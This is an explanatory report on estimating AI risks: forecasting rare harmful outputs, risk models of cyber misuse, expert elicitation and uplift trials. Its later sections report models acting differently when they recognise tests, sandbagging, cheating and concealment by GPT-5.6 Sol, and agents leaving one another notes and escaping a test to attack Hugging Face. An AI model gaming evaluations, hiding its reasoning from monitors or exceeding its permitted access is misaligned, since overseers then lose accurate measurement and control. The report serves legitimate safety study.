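| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 (forecast) |

In this example, a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.4. An auditor who copied the formula with the wrong sign would forecast 0.99 instead of 0.02 for the highest probability among 100,000 queries. The auditor can easily catch this mistake by checking that the formula reproduces the test scores.

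On the same line, the thousand riskiest of the 100,000 queries would together produce about 0.5 harmful answers on average if users sent each of them once. The chance of at least one harmful answer would be about 40 per cent, although no single query has more than about a 2 per cent chance of producing one. Fixing only the riskiest query would barely reduce this combined chance, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. They found that it could be high even when no individual query was likely to produce a harmful answer.

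### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using two Claude models and versions of both from before their final training. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 per cent of the time.

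The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, equivalent to a factor of 50. If 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. When the team used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

Calculating the probability of one sentence takes little compute, but it leaves out other ways of giving the same dangerous information. In a smaller experiment, the team collected 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers that contained a telltale word. In 75 per cent of cases, the team correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

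The pharmacy auditor would need this more resource-intensive version, because an assistant can word a dangerous dose in countless ways. Measuring a probability of one in 1,000 takes several thousand answers to the same question. Pharmacists would also have to check the answers the judge flags, because its false alarms would outnumber the real failures.

Newer tests of the method have had conflicting results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 309 harmful requests, each reworded 25 times, and randomly assigned 30 per cent of the 7,725 versions to the test and the rest to simulated use. The forecasts were close to the actual risk. But almost every request would have had versions in both groups, and the simulated-use group was little more than twice the size of the test group, so this was much easier than forecasting for a new product.

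Schwarzer and Niekum set a harder test. They used real prompts that WildChat marks as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast based on 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the most capable commercial models of 2026. Feng and colleagues also left out the most expensive models, so their success in predicting repeated attacks may not apply to those models either.

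Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes. First, the queries in the test vary by chance, which tends to make the forecast too high when the line is fitted in the usual way. Second, the true relationship may be curved instead of straight, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Third, the test may contain no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of query, which makes the forecast too low.

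Suppose one pharmacy question in 5,000 is about a drug that the assistant always gets wrong. A test of 1,000 questions has an 82 per cent chance of including none of these questions, while 100,000 real questions would include about 20. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores would all come from questions about other drugs, and extending the line through those scores, by any method, could not reveal the failures on this drug.

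Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model so that its highest scores follow a line more closely. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. A developer could use the method, but the pharmacy's auditor can't retrain the model, so they have to rely on separate tests of unusual drugs.

### Making rare failures easier to observe

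An auditor can also sample rare failures more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards, as the auditor of the bank's chatbot did with loan conversations. This is called importance sampling when the auditor chooses inputs that are likely to cause failures. If questions about methotrexate are 100 times as common in the test as in the logs, each failure on one gets a hundredth of the usual weight. The estimate is right on average as long as the test still includes every kind of question that can cause a failure. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately causing many severe failures can itself be dangerous. That is a serious concern for an agent with access to real systems, but not for a chatbot whose answers only the auditor reads.

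A model may fail on a query too rarely for an auditor to measure the rate by repeating the query. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes breaking probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion into steps. If 1 answer in 100 reaches a first level of danger, 1 in 100 of those reaches a second, and 1 in 100 of those is a failure, the auditor can measure each 1-in-100 rate and multiply them to get an overall probability of one in a million.

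*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea while the model is still writing. At intervals, the method moves the sampling budget towards the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the failure, and it uses weights so that the final estimate still reflects the original model's probabilities. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling gives. The method chooses among unfinished answers using the model's internal activity, so an auditor who has only the public interface can't apply it.

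### When users, attackers or failures behave differently

Both the beta formula and the line fitted to the highest scores assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, not their type. If the pharmacy opens its assistant to hospital patients, who take more drugs at once, a forecast based on ordinary customers' queries could be far too low, even if the line fitted perfectly. The auditor would have to collect new queries and fit a new line. The assistant's behaviour can also change after release, which would make the old scores useless.

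Attackers who learn from their failures break a different assumption, that the chance of success stays the same from one try to the next. Suppose an attacker's first try has a 1 per cent chance of success, and they learn enough from each failure to raise the chance on the next try by one percentage point. After ten tries, their chance of having succeeded is 43 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if they had learned nothing. Attackers may also post successful prompts online. A thousand others can then succeed on their first try, and the distribution of success rates that the red team measured no longer describes them.

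The company can also adapt, which makes the forecasts too high. If the pharmacy's app blocks an account after five refused requests for dangerous advice, the success rate over 1,000 tries doesn't apply to someone with a single account. With the simulated beta distribution, the chance of success is 29 per cent in five tries, compared with 89 per cent in 1,000. The auditor should find out how easily people can open new accounts before using the lower figure.

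Tries and conversations may also depend on each other. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that start in a fresh session, because a model that remembers earlier tasks can repeat an earlier mistake. An error in a shared database can also make many conversations fail together. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant fails 100 times a month on average. If the failures are independent, most months will have between 80 and 120. If they all come from a database error that appears in one month out of ten, nine months will have none and the other will have 1,000. The average is the same, but a chain that planned for 120 dangerous conversations won't have enough pharmacists to call 1,000 customers.

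## Turning failure rates into expected harm

The test suggests that about 7,800 of the pharmacy assistant's million conversations a month contain dangerous dosage advice. Most of them will injure nobody, because the customer ignores the advice or takes the wrong dose without coming to harm. Suppose 5 per cent of the customers act on the advice, and 2 per cent of those who act suffer an injury. The expected number of injuries is:

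7,800 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 7.8 a month

That is about four times the two injuries a month that the chain will accept.

The uncertainty from the test carries over to this figure. The simulated range of zero to 15,000 dangerous conversations becomes zero to 15 injuries. If all the test's estimates are at their worst at once, there are 20,000 dangerous conversations and 20 injuries. But the auditor has only assumed the 5 and the 2 per cent. If each share could be three times higher, the top of the range becomes:

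20 × 3 × 3 = 180 a month

As with the failure rate, a simulation gives a more realistic range. If the auditor is 95 per cent sure that each share is within a factor of three of the assumed figure, and draws the failure rate and both shares at random many times, about 95 per cent of the results fall between zero and roughly 40 injuries. If the auditor knew the failure rate exactly, the range would still be about 1.7 to 37. The top of the range would hardly fall because most of the remaining doubt is about what customers do with the advice and what happens to them.

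The auditor can measure the share of customers who act on dangerous advice. Pharmacists could check the judge's flags in about 30,000 logged conversations to find 200 dangerous ones, then call those customers to correct the advice and ask what they had already taken. If 10 of the 200 had acted on the advice, the 95 per cent interval for that share would be 2.7 to 9 per cent. The calls would provide almost no information about the chance of injury, because at an injury rate of 2 per cent, the expected number of injuries among ten people is only 0.2. To estimate that chance, the auditor would need hospital or poison-centre records, or the judgement of specialists.

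When the chain set its limit, it assumed that one dangerous conversation in 50 ends in an injury, which would mean 156 injuries a month from the same 7,800 conversations. The two new shares imply a rate of one in 1,000. Under that assumption, the chain could relax its limit from 1 dangerous conversation in 10,000 to 1 in 500, so a manager who had seen the test result would have an obvious reason to prefer the lower rate. Until there is better evidence, the auditor should show the result under both assumptions.

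Some of these injuries might also happen without the assistant, because customers would ask a pharmacist, search the web or guess, and some would still get the dose wrong. The marginal risk is the risk with the AI system minus the risk without it. If the same customers would suffer five injuries a month without the assistant, its marginal risk is about three. If they would suffer twelve, the assistant prevents about four a month, even though it gives 7,800 people dangerous advice. The chain would need this comparison to decide whether to switch the assistant off.

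### A risk model in six steps

A risk model is a calculation like this one with every step written out. It is harder to build when harm requires someone to misuse the AI system, because the number of people who try is also unknown. Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI describe a six-step method. An invented example about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, shows how the steps fit together.

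The modeller first chooses scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. In cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues' lists would produce 560 combinations, far too many to model. They keep those that are plausible and common in past attacks, and add a few new ones that AI might make possible. The invented scenario here is criminal groups attacking medium-sized companies with ransomware.

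Next, the modeller breaks the scenario into parameters: the number of groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success can be split further. Suppose a group can get into a company's network through a deceptive email, which works 25 per cent of the time, or through unpatched software, which works 20 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.75 × 0.80, or 40 per cent. The group must then spread through the network (50 per cent) and get the company's data locked before anyone stops it (50 per cent). All of these steps are necessary, so the modeller multiplies them:

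0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 10%

Each of these probabilities assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Splitting an attack into smaller steps makes the probabilities easier to estimate and shows where attackers get stuck, but the modeller may leave out a route that an expert would have allowed for in an overall guess. Two experts may also have different attacks in mind when they estimate the same step.

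The third step is to estimate the baseline, the risk when attackers use little or no AI. The modeller relies on past incidents, published statistics and a specialist's review. The data are poor because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often conceal attacks. To check whether a reviewer would notice errors, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for those three, before sending them all to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. The test is a good idea, but it was small, with only one reviewer.

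The modeller then selects key risk indicators, measurements of an AI system that give indirect evidence about the parameters. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks. Red teaming and experiments with human users give fuller evidence, but they cost more and apply only to the model tested. A suitable benchmark has tasks that resemble the attack, is accepted by researchers, and is still too hard for the best models.

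In the fifth step, experts estimate how each parameter changes when attackers have a model with a given benchmark score. The change is the uplift. In the invented scenario, they might give these figures:

| Parameter | Without the model | With the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per group each year | 4 | 6 | × 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
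| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.2 million | × 1.1 |
| Expected damage each year | $40 million | About $119 million | × 2.97 |

The marginal risk is about $79 million a year. The expected damage almost tripled, although no parameter rose by more than half. An evaluator who measured only the chance of success would have predicted total damage of $60 million a year.

The final step is a simulation that carries the experts' uncertainty through to the total. For quantities such as the number of groups, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is:

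(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose an expert thinks 60 groups is most likely, but that there could be as few as 40 or as many as 200. The weighted average is (40 + 4 × 60 + 200)/6, or 80 groups, and using it instead of 60 raises the expected damage from $119 million to $158 million. Multiplying best guesses therefore underestimates the expected damage when the true values could be much further above the guesses than below them.

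In each round, the simulation takes every parameter from the same randomly chosen expert, so it never combines one expert's estimate with another's. If one expert expects 40 attacks with a 5 per cent chance of success and another expects 100 with a 20 per cent chance, they predict 2 and 20 successes respectively, an average of 11. Averaging the parameters before multiplying gives 70 × 12.5 per cent, or 8.75, which is too low.

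### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from the diversion of a company's invoice payments by an amateur to the sabotage of a power grid by a state agency. With the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine, and the amateur's scenario had the largest proportional increase. The parameter that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

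The estimated risk fell for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. These decreases are poor evidence that AI makes the attacks less dangerous, because Murray and colleagues found that some of the baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, while the ranges with AI were narrower and more symmetrical. In the invented scenario, replacing the range of 40 to 200 groups with 50 to 70 would lower the average from 80 to 60, even though the best guess stayed at 60. Another possible explanation for the decreases is that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

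Most of the estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Nine of the 43 human experts whom Murray and colleagues invited took part, and they worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. There, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The increase in total risk based on the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the model's.

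Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The result for seven of nine scenarios is better treated as a hypothesis, since it depends heavily on one language model's estimates. It is also out of date, because models that could complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network came out only in 2026.

### Asking experts for numbers

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get numerical estimates from specialists when nobody has measured the quantity. The nuclear industry has used it for decades. Murray and colleagues follow the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts study the evidence and each make a private estimate. They then discuss their reasons with a facilitator and privately revise their numbers, which are then combined mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings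 and share evidence, so the experts don't have to agree.

For each parameter, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The pharmacy auditor could ask six pharmacists how often a customer who takes a dangerous dose is injured. One might answer at least 0.5 per cent, at most 10 per cent, and most likely 2 per cent, with 80 per cent confidence in the range. Experts are supposed to be less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when they are asked for a 95 per cent range.

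In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) connected a benchmark with a probability by asking experts about a hypothetical model. They chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking contests. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five. The researchers showed experts one task at a time and asked how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model, "assuming that this specific task is the hardest task that the LLM can solve". Professional forecasters in another study had estimated the group's chance without a model at 25 per cent.

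The experts put the chance at 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. They had worked in two groups, and these ranges don't show how much the groups disagreed. The groups' final answers averaged 28 and 27 per cent on the easiest task, but on a task that had taken the fastest team about four hours, Group A averaged 58 per cent and Group B 33 per cent. Since the baseline was 25 per cent, Group A expected about four times as much uplift from a model that could solve that task as Group B did.

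Both groups had seen the same evidence. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B replied that contest tasks are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems. It added that few criminals know how to get the best from a model. More Cybench results wouldn't settle this, because the groups disagree about how much a model that does well on Cybench would help criminals. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real activity.

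Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together. On the four-hour task, Group A's first answers were 40, 55 and 60 per cent, and its final answers were 55, 60 and 60. Group B's two members moved from 32 and 35 per cent to 33 each. With only one group, the researchers would have reported a much narrower range and had no way of knowing it was too narrow.

The study was a small pilot. Seven experts finished the two-hour workshop, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misunderstood the question. The others differed slightly in how they read it, for example whether the model solves the task once or every time. The later method defines "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimate with every task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

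### Language models in place of experts

A full elicitation takes months of specialists' time. In the nine-scenario study, each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates for the ransomware model alone, one for each of ten parameters at each of five levels of AI capability. Researchers have therefore started to use language models in place of a panel of experts.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave five copies of a model different professional backgrounds, had each write an estimate with reasons, and had another copy summarise the arguments before a second round of estimates. Nobody knows the true chance that a hypothetical attack succeeds, so they first checked the method on figures they could verify. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. Across three benchmarks, predictions from panels of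 GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for predicting the average of the other agents' scores.

The panels were much worse at stating their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark. Using those ranges in a risk model without correcting them would understate the uncertainty in the total. Predicting a benchmark score from 20 similar scores is also much easier than predicting how criminals will behave, so a high correlation on benchmarks may not carry over to the parameters of a risk model.

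When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the Cybench study, GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1 differed from Group A by 12.8 points and consistently gave higher risk estimates. GPT-5.1's agreement with Group A doesn't show which human group was right.

They also repeated the ransomware study that nine human experts had completed. The panels' estimates of probabilities were fairly close to the human experts', but their estimates of the numbers of attackers and attempts differed. Claude Opus 4.1 estimated that the more capable AI systems would increase these numbers more than the human experts did, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given lower estimates of quantities in the original study. Because the error has no consistent direction, an auditor can't correct for it by raising or lowering every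 estimate.

Agreement within a panel can be misleading too. When one model played five characters, their answers differed by 2.4 percentage points on average before the discussion and 0.5 afterwards. When different models played the same character, the answers differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. A panel drawn from a single model therefore mostly measures how consistent that model is. An auditor would learn more by running several models and looking at the first round of answers.

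The best argument for these panels is that someone can easily question them again, whereas a human panel would have to reconvene. Both panels estimated oddly low ransom payments, below the level without AI, and their written reasoning showed why. The instructions listed a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000. Most of the characters had multiplied the two, although the question was only about victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates moved to within 6 per cent of the human ones.

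### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people, instead of relying on opinion. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare how many succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

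The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question was how many people would complete all three of the tasks at the core of that process. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). These numbers are far too small to show that the models made people worse at the tasks, or that they made no difference. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

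Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to the data from all five tasks and estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that access helps at all was 85.5 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. But there is other evidence that language models helped somewhat. The group with access was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner.

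The trial was also a rare test of the kind of forecast used in risk models. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of people would complete the core tasks without a language model and 27 per cent with one. The second figure was about five times too high, and the results didn't show the predicted doubling.

Results from computer-based tasks were also a poor guide to performance in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on answering biology questions and writing code. Language models multiplied their odds of being correct by 4.16 and raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Laboratory work also requires skills that are hard to put into words. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

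A modeller can use the 1.42 to adjust one parameter, the chance that a novice completes this sort of laboratory task with help from mid-2025 models. If the baseline chance is 20 per cent, the adjusted chance is 28 per cent, with a range of 15 to 52. The modeller should carry the whole range into the simulation. Entering "no effect" because the main result wasn't statistically significant would discard most of what the trial found.

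Applying the 1.42 separately to each of three tasks in a row would be a mistake. That would give an uplift of 1.42³, or about 2.9, for the sequence, but Hong and colleagues estimate 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

The trial leaves most of the other parameters unknown, including how many people would try, how often, and how much harm they would do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial didn't test whether a model helps people obtain equipment and materials. They also never had to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because participants had four hours of training in using language models, 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both models and users are likely to improve. A risk model for 2026 would have to raise the estimate,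 and the modeller would again have to rely on expert opinion to decide by how much.

### The argument over putting numbers on risk

Critics of this kind of modelling can object that its results look like measurements but rest on guesses. The marginal risk of $79 million in the invented scenario rests on eight, four about the situation without the model and four about the situation with it. A manager may remember that figure but forget its range. Replacing Group A's estimate with Group B's would change the chance of success by a factor of nearly two, which a reader could not tell from the total alone.

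Murray and colleagues reply that people make these guesses anyway, and that stating them as numbers makes them visible. Both groups in the Cybench study could have agreed that "AI significantly increases the risk". Nobody discovered that they disagreed, or why, until they had to write down their estimates of 58 and 33 per cent. Numerical predictions can also be checked against later events in a way that adjectives can't. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses don't change, somebody has to explain the difference.

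In practice, this check is weak because AI systems, defences and criminal habits all change at once, making it hard to attribute a rise or fall in attacks to a particular model. A more promising approach is to publish predictions before an uplift trial and compare them with the results. The forecasts for Hong and colleagues' trial show that this can work, and that the first predictions may be inaccurate.

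The total covers only the scenarios that somebody modelled, which is a harder problem. Murray and colleagues accept that their selection favours familiar attacks, and in December 2025 they thought this was reasonable for the following 12 months. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, with no criminal directing them. All nine published scenarios start with human attackers, so none would have covered this. A low total for nine scenarios therefore can't establish that an AI system is safe, although one incident doesn't prove that unfamiliar scenarios account for much of the total damage.

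Marginal risk is also hard to estimate for events that have never happened. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the historical baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. The modeller has to estimate the risk with AI from scratch.

When the steps in a risk model depend on one another, multiplying their averages can give the wrong total, even if each average is right. Suppose the number of ransomware groups is equally likely to be 20 or 80, and the chance of success is equally likely to be 5 or 15 per cent. The averages are 50 groups and 10 per cent, as in the baseline. If the two are unrelated, the expected damage is still $40 million. But more criminals may join in when attacks are easier. If there are always 80 groups when the chance of success is 15 per cent, and 20 when it is 5 per cent, the expected damage is $52 million. The published models don't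 include this link. They also assume that the benchmark scores are accurate. If testers failed to elicit a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperformed, every estimate based on its scores would be too low.

Rare disasters cause a similar problem. A 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that costs $10 billion adds $100 million to the expected annual damage, more than twice the baseline. Experts thinking about a typical attack may leave such an attack out of their estimates. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these extremes separately.

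Saturated benchmarks, on which the best AI systems get nearly everything right, limit how long a risk model stays useful. Experts can estimate the harm from a system that solves the hardest task, but more capable systems can't score any higher. With the same benchmark, the estimated risk would stay constant even as AI systems became more dangerous, so the modeller needs a harder benchmark and a new round of expert elicitation.

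These objections are a good reason to distrust the totals, but a much weaker reason to skip the calculation. The ransomware example shows that several small changes can multiply into a large one, and the pharmacy example shows that more testing would barely narrow the range. Neither conclusion depends on the exact figures, and both would be hard to reach without numbers.

### Using coarse bands

Some of the false precision disappears if assessors choose from broad ranges instead of giving exact numbers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose bands that span orders of magnitude, so that an assessor might only have to decide whether a probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. They combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, in a matrix with ten risk levels. They calculate likelihood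 from three probabilities:

chance that the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it × chance that the misuse causes harm

Choosing a band is quicker than estimating every step of an attack, and assessors who can't agree on a number may well agree on a band. The two Cybench groups would both have chosen "10 to 100 per cent". That agreement is an advantage for some purposes but not others, because the band fairly describes what the experts knew but hides the disagreement that made their study worth reading.

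Bands don't remove the uncertainty in a chain of estimates either. If each of the three probabilities has a band spanning a factor of ten, their product can fall anywhere in a range spanning a factor of 1,000. Bands can also record one change and miss another of almost the same proportion. With bands of $10 million to $100 million and $100 million to $1 billion, the invented ransomware risk moves up a band when it nearly triples from $40 million to $119 million, but stays in the same band when it nearly triples from $20 million to $59 million.

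For the pharmacy, the best estimate of 8 injuries a month falls in the band of 1 to 10, and the simulated range extends well into the next band. A band may be enough for the chain to decide that the problem is serious, but it doesn't help in choosing a repair. A new filter that halved the number of dangerous conversations would prevent about four injuries a month, and the estimate would stay in the same band.

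## Checking whether test results hold after release

The estimate of about eight injuries a month applies to release 3.2 of the pharmacy assistant, with the customers and instructions it had when the auditor sampled the logs. Applying it to another release or a later year requires further assumptions, any of which can be wrong even if the auditor measured everything correctly.

### Models that recognise a test

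Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make a measured failure rate far too low. Suppose the auditor tries release 3.3 on invented conversations before any customer uses it. The assistant recognises 80 per cent of them as tests and gives dangerous advice in 0.2 per cent of those, but in 1.2 per cent of the rest. The measured rate is:

0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 1.2% = 0.4%

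With real customers the rate would be about 1.2 per cent, three times as high. The 2,000 conversations from the logs largely avoid this problem because the assistant was answering real customers. Tests can also overstate the rate. OpenAI notes that a model may behave carelessly because it mistakes its setting for a toy environment.

GPT-5.2 could identify almost every traditional test when OpenAI asked, but a model may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had another model search the chain of thought for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed slightly more than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests. It did so especially often on impossible coding tasks and hardly ever in replayed conversations.

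Apollo Research seemed to find the opposite. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. Both findings could be right, since metagaming is a broader category and the tests may have differed. But Apollo's result doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol recognises fewer tests, because the model may recognise just as many and mention fewer.

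Unmentioned recognition also spoils the obvious correction, which is to discard every conversation in which the model mentions a test. Suppose the pharmacy assistant mentions only half of the tests it recognises. Out of every 100 conversations, the auditor discards 40 and keeps 60, of which the assistant silently recognised 40. The corrected rate is:

(40 × 0.2% + 20 × 1.2%) / 60 ≈ 0.53%

That is still less than half the rate with customers.

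The chain of thought remains useful evidence as long as models can't easily control what they write there. OpenAI measures this control by giving models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. GPT-5.6 Sol complied in only 1.3 per cent of chains of thought about 5,000 tokens (pieces of text) long, up from 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. Software that read the chain of thought detected misbehaviour much better than software that saw only actions and final answers. On impossible coding tasks, the software that read the chain of thought caught less misbehaviour with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, partly because some misleading claims appeared only in the final answer.

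An auditor can also measure the effect of awareness without relying on what the model writes, by changing who seems to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Transluce did this in August 2026. On the same tasks, models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab's employee, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes stated in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. A paired-prompt audit like this can only measure the effect of cues that the auditor thinks to vary.

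Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior without the model detecting the audit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Chiodo's method is better for estimating how often known failures occur in ordinary use. It can't replace tests before release, because failures found in real use have already reached customers.

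### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of its abilities could also fail on purpose. If it can solve 60 per cent of the tasks but withholds a third of its solutions, it scores 40 per cent, and an auditor can't tell from the score alone whether that is the model's real limit.

The auditor can check whether a model fails easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind, or scores better when nothing seems to depend on the result. Neither pattern proves that the model is underperforming on purpose, since models have uneven abilities and ordinary changes of wording affect their scores. A plan to fail in the chain of thought is much stronger evidence, but not finding one is only weak evidence that the model performed as well as it could.

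In June 2026 METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were obvious enough for METR and OpenAI to notice. This suggested to METR that they would also notice worse tendencies, such as pretending to share the developer's aims. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. A fall in the measured rate of misbehaviour could therefore mean that a model has become safer or that the test no longer detects its misbehaviour. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test can't determine which, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

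### Too little effort in the test

A test can also underestimate a model's capabilities if testers give the model too little time, too few tools or poor instructions. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound because longer runs, further training or different software around the model could reveal greater capabilities.

An auditor can check whether a test understates what a model can do by repeating it with larger budgets. Suppose an agent completes 10 per cent of simulated attacks with one hour of computing time, 16 per cent with two hours and 23 per cent with four. The rate is still rising, so the auditor should report "at least 23 per cent, with up to four hours". If the rates were 10, 12 and 12 per cent, more time probably wouldn't help much, although a better tool still might. OpenAI published curves of score against budget for GPT-5.6 instead of single scores.

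### Changes after the audit

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, kept the July version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Anyone who reads an audit of "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore needs to know both which version the auditor tested and which version they themselves are using.

Changing the instructions can matter more than changing the model. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company measured how often models tried to break into computer systems outside their task during a cybersecurity test. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of its previous level when the models ran with Codex's own instructions and software. A low rate measured in that setup is therefore weak evidence of how the same model behaves outside it. OpenAI had already noticed that instructions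 emphasising persistence could make GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour more pronounced.

Changes in users are easier to detect than changes in attackers. The pharmacy's auditor found that 2 per cent of conversations were about a child's dose. If that share hasn't changed, a new random sample of 2,000 should contain about 40 such conversations, usually between 28 and 52. A count of 60 would be a good reason to recalculate the total, because the assistant fails more often on those questions. Attackers are rare in a random sample, so the chain should also track refused requests and reports of new attacks.

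### What the assessments missed at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI was running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never intended to release. Two assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol had appeared, or were about to appear, when the attack started.

On 26 June, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, and it was reassured in part by OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use. OpenAI published its own safety report on 9 July. In OpenAI's tests, the model could find weaknesses but was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". OpenAI also warned that the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

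When that report came out, agents in the test had already been on the internet for a day. OpenAI later reconstructed the following sequence, in which the "software store" is an internal service that agents could install packages from.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in the software store and used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of the activity |
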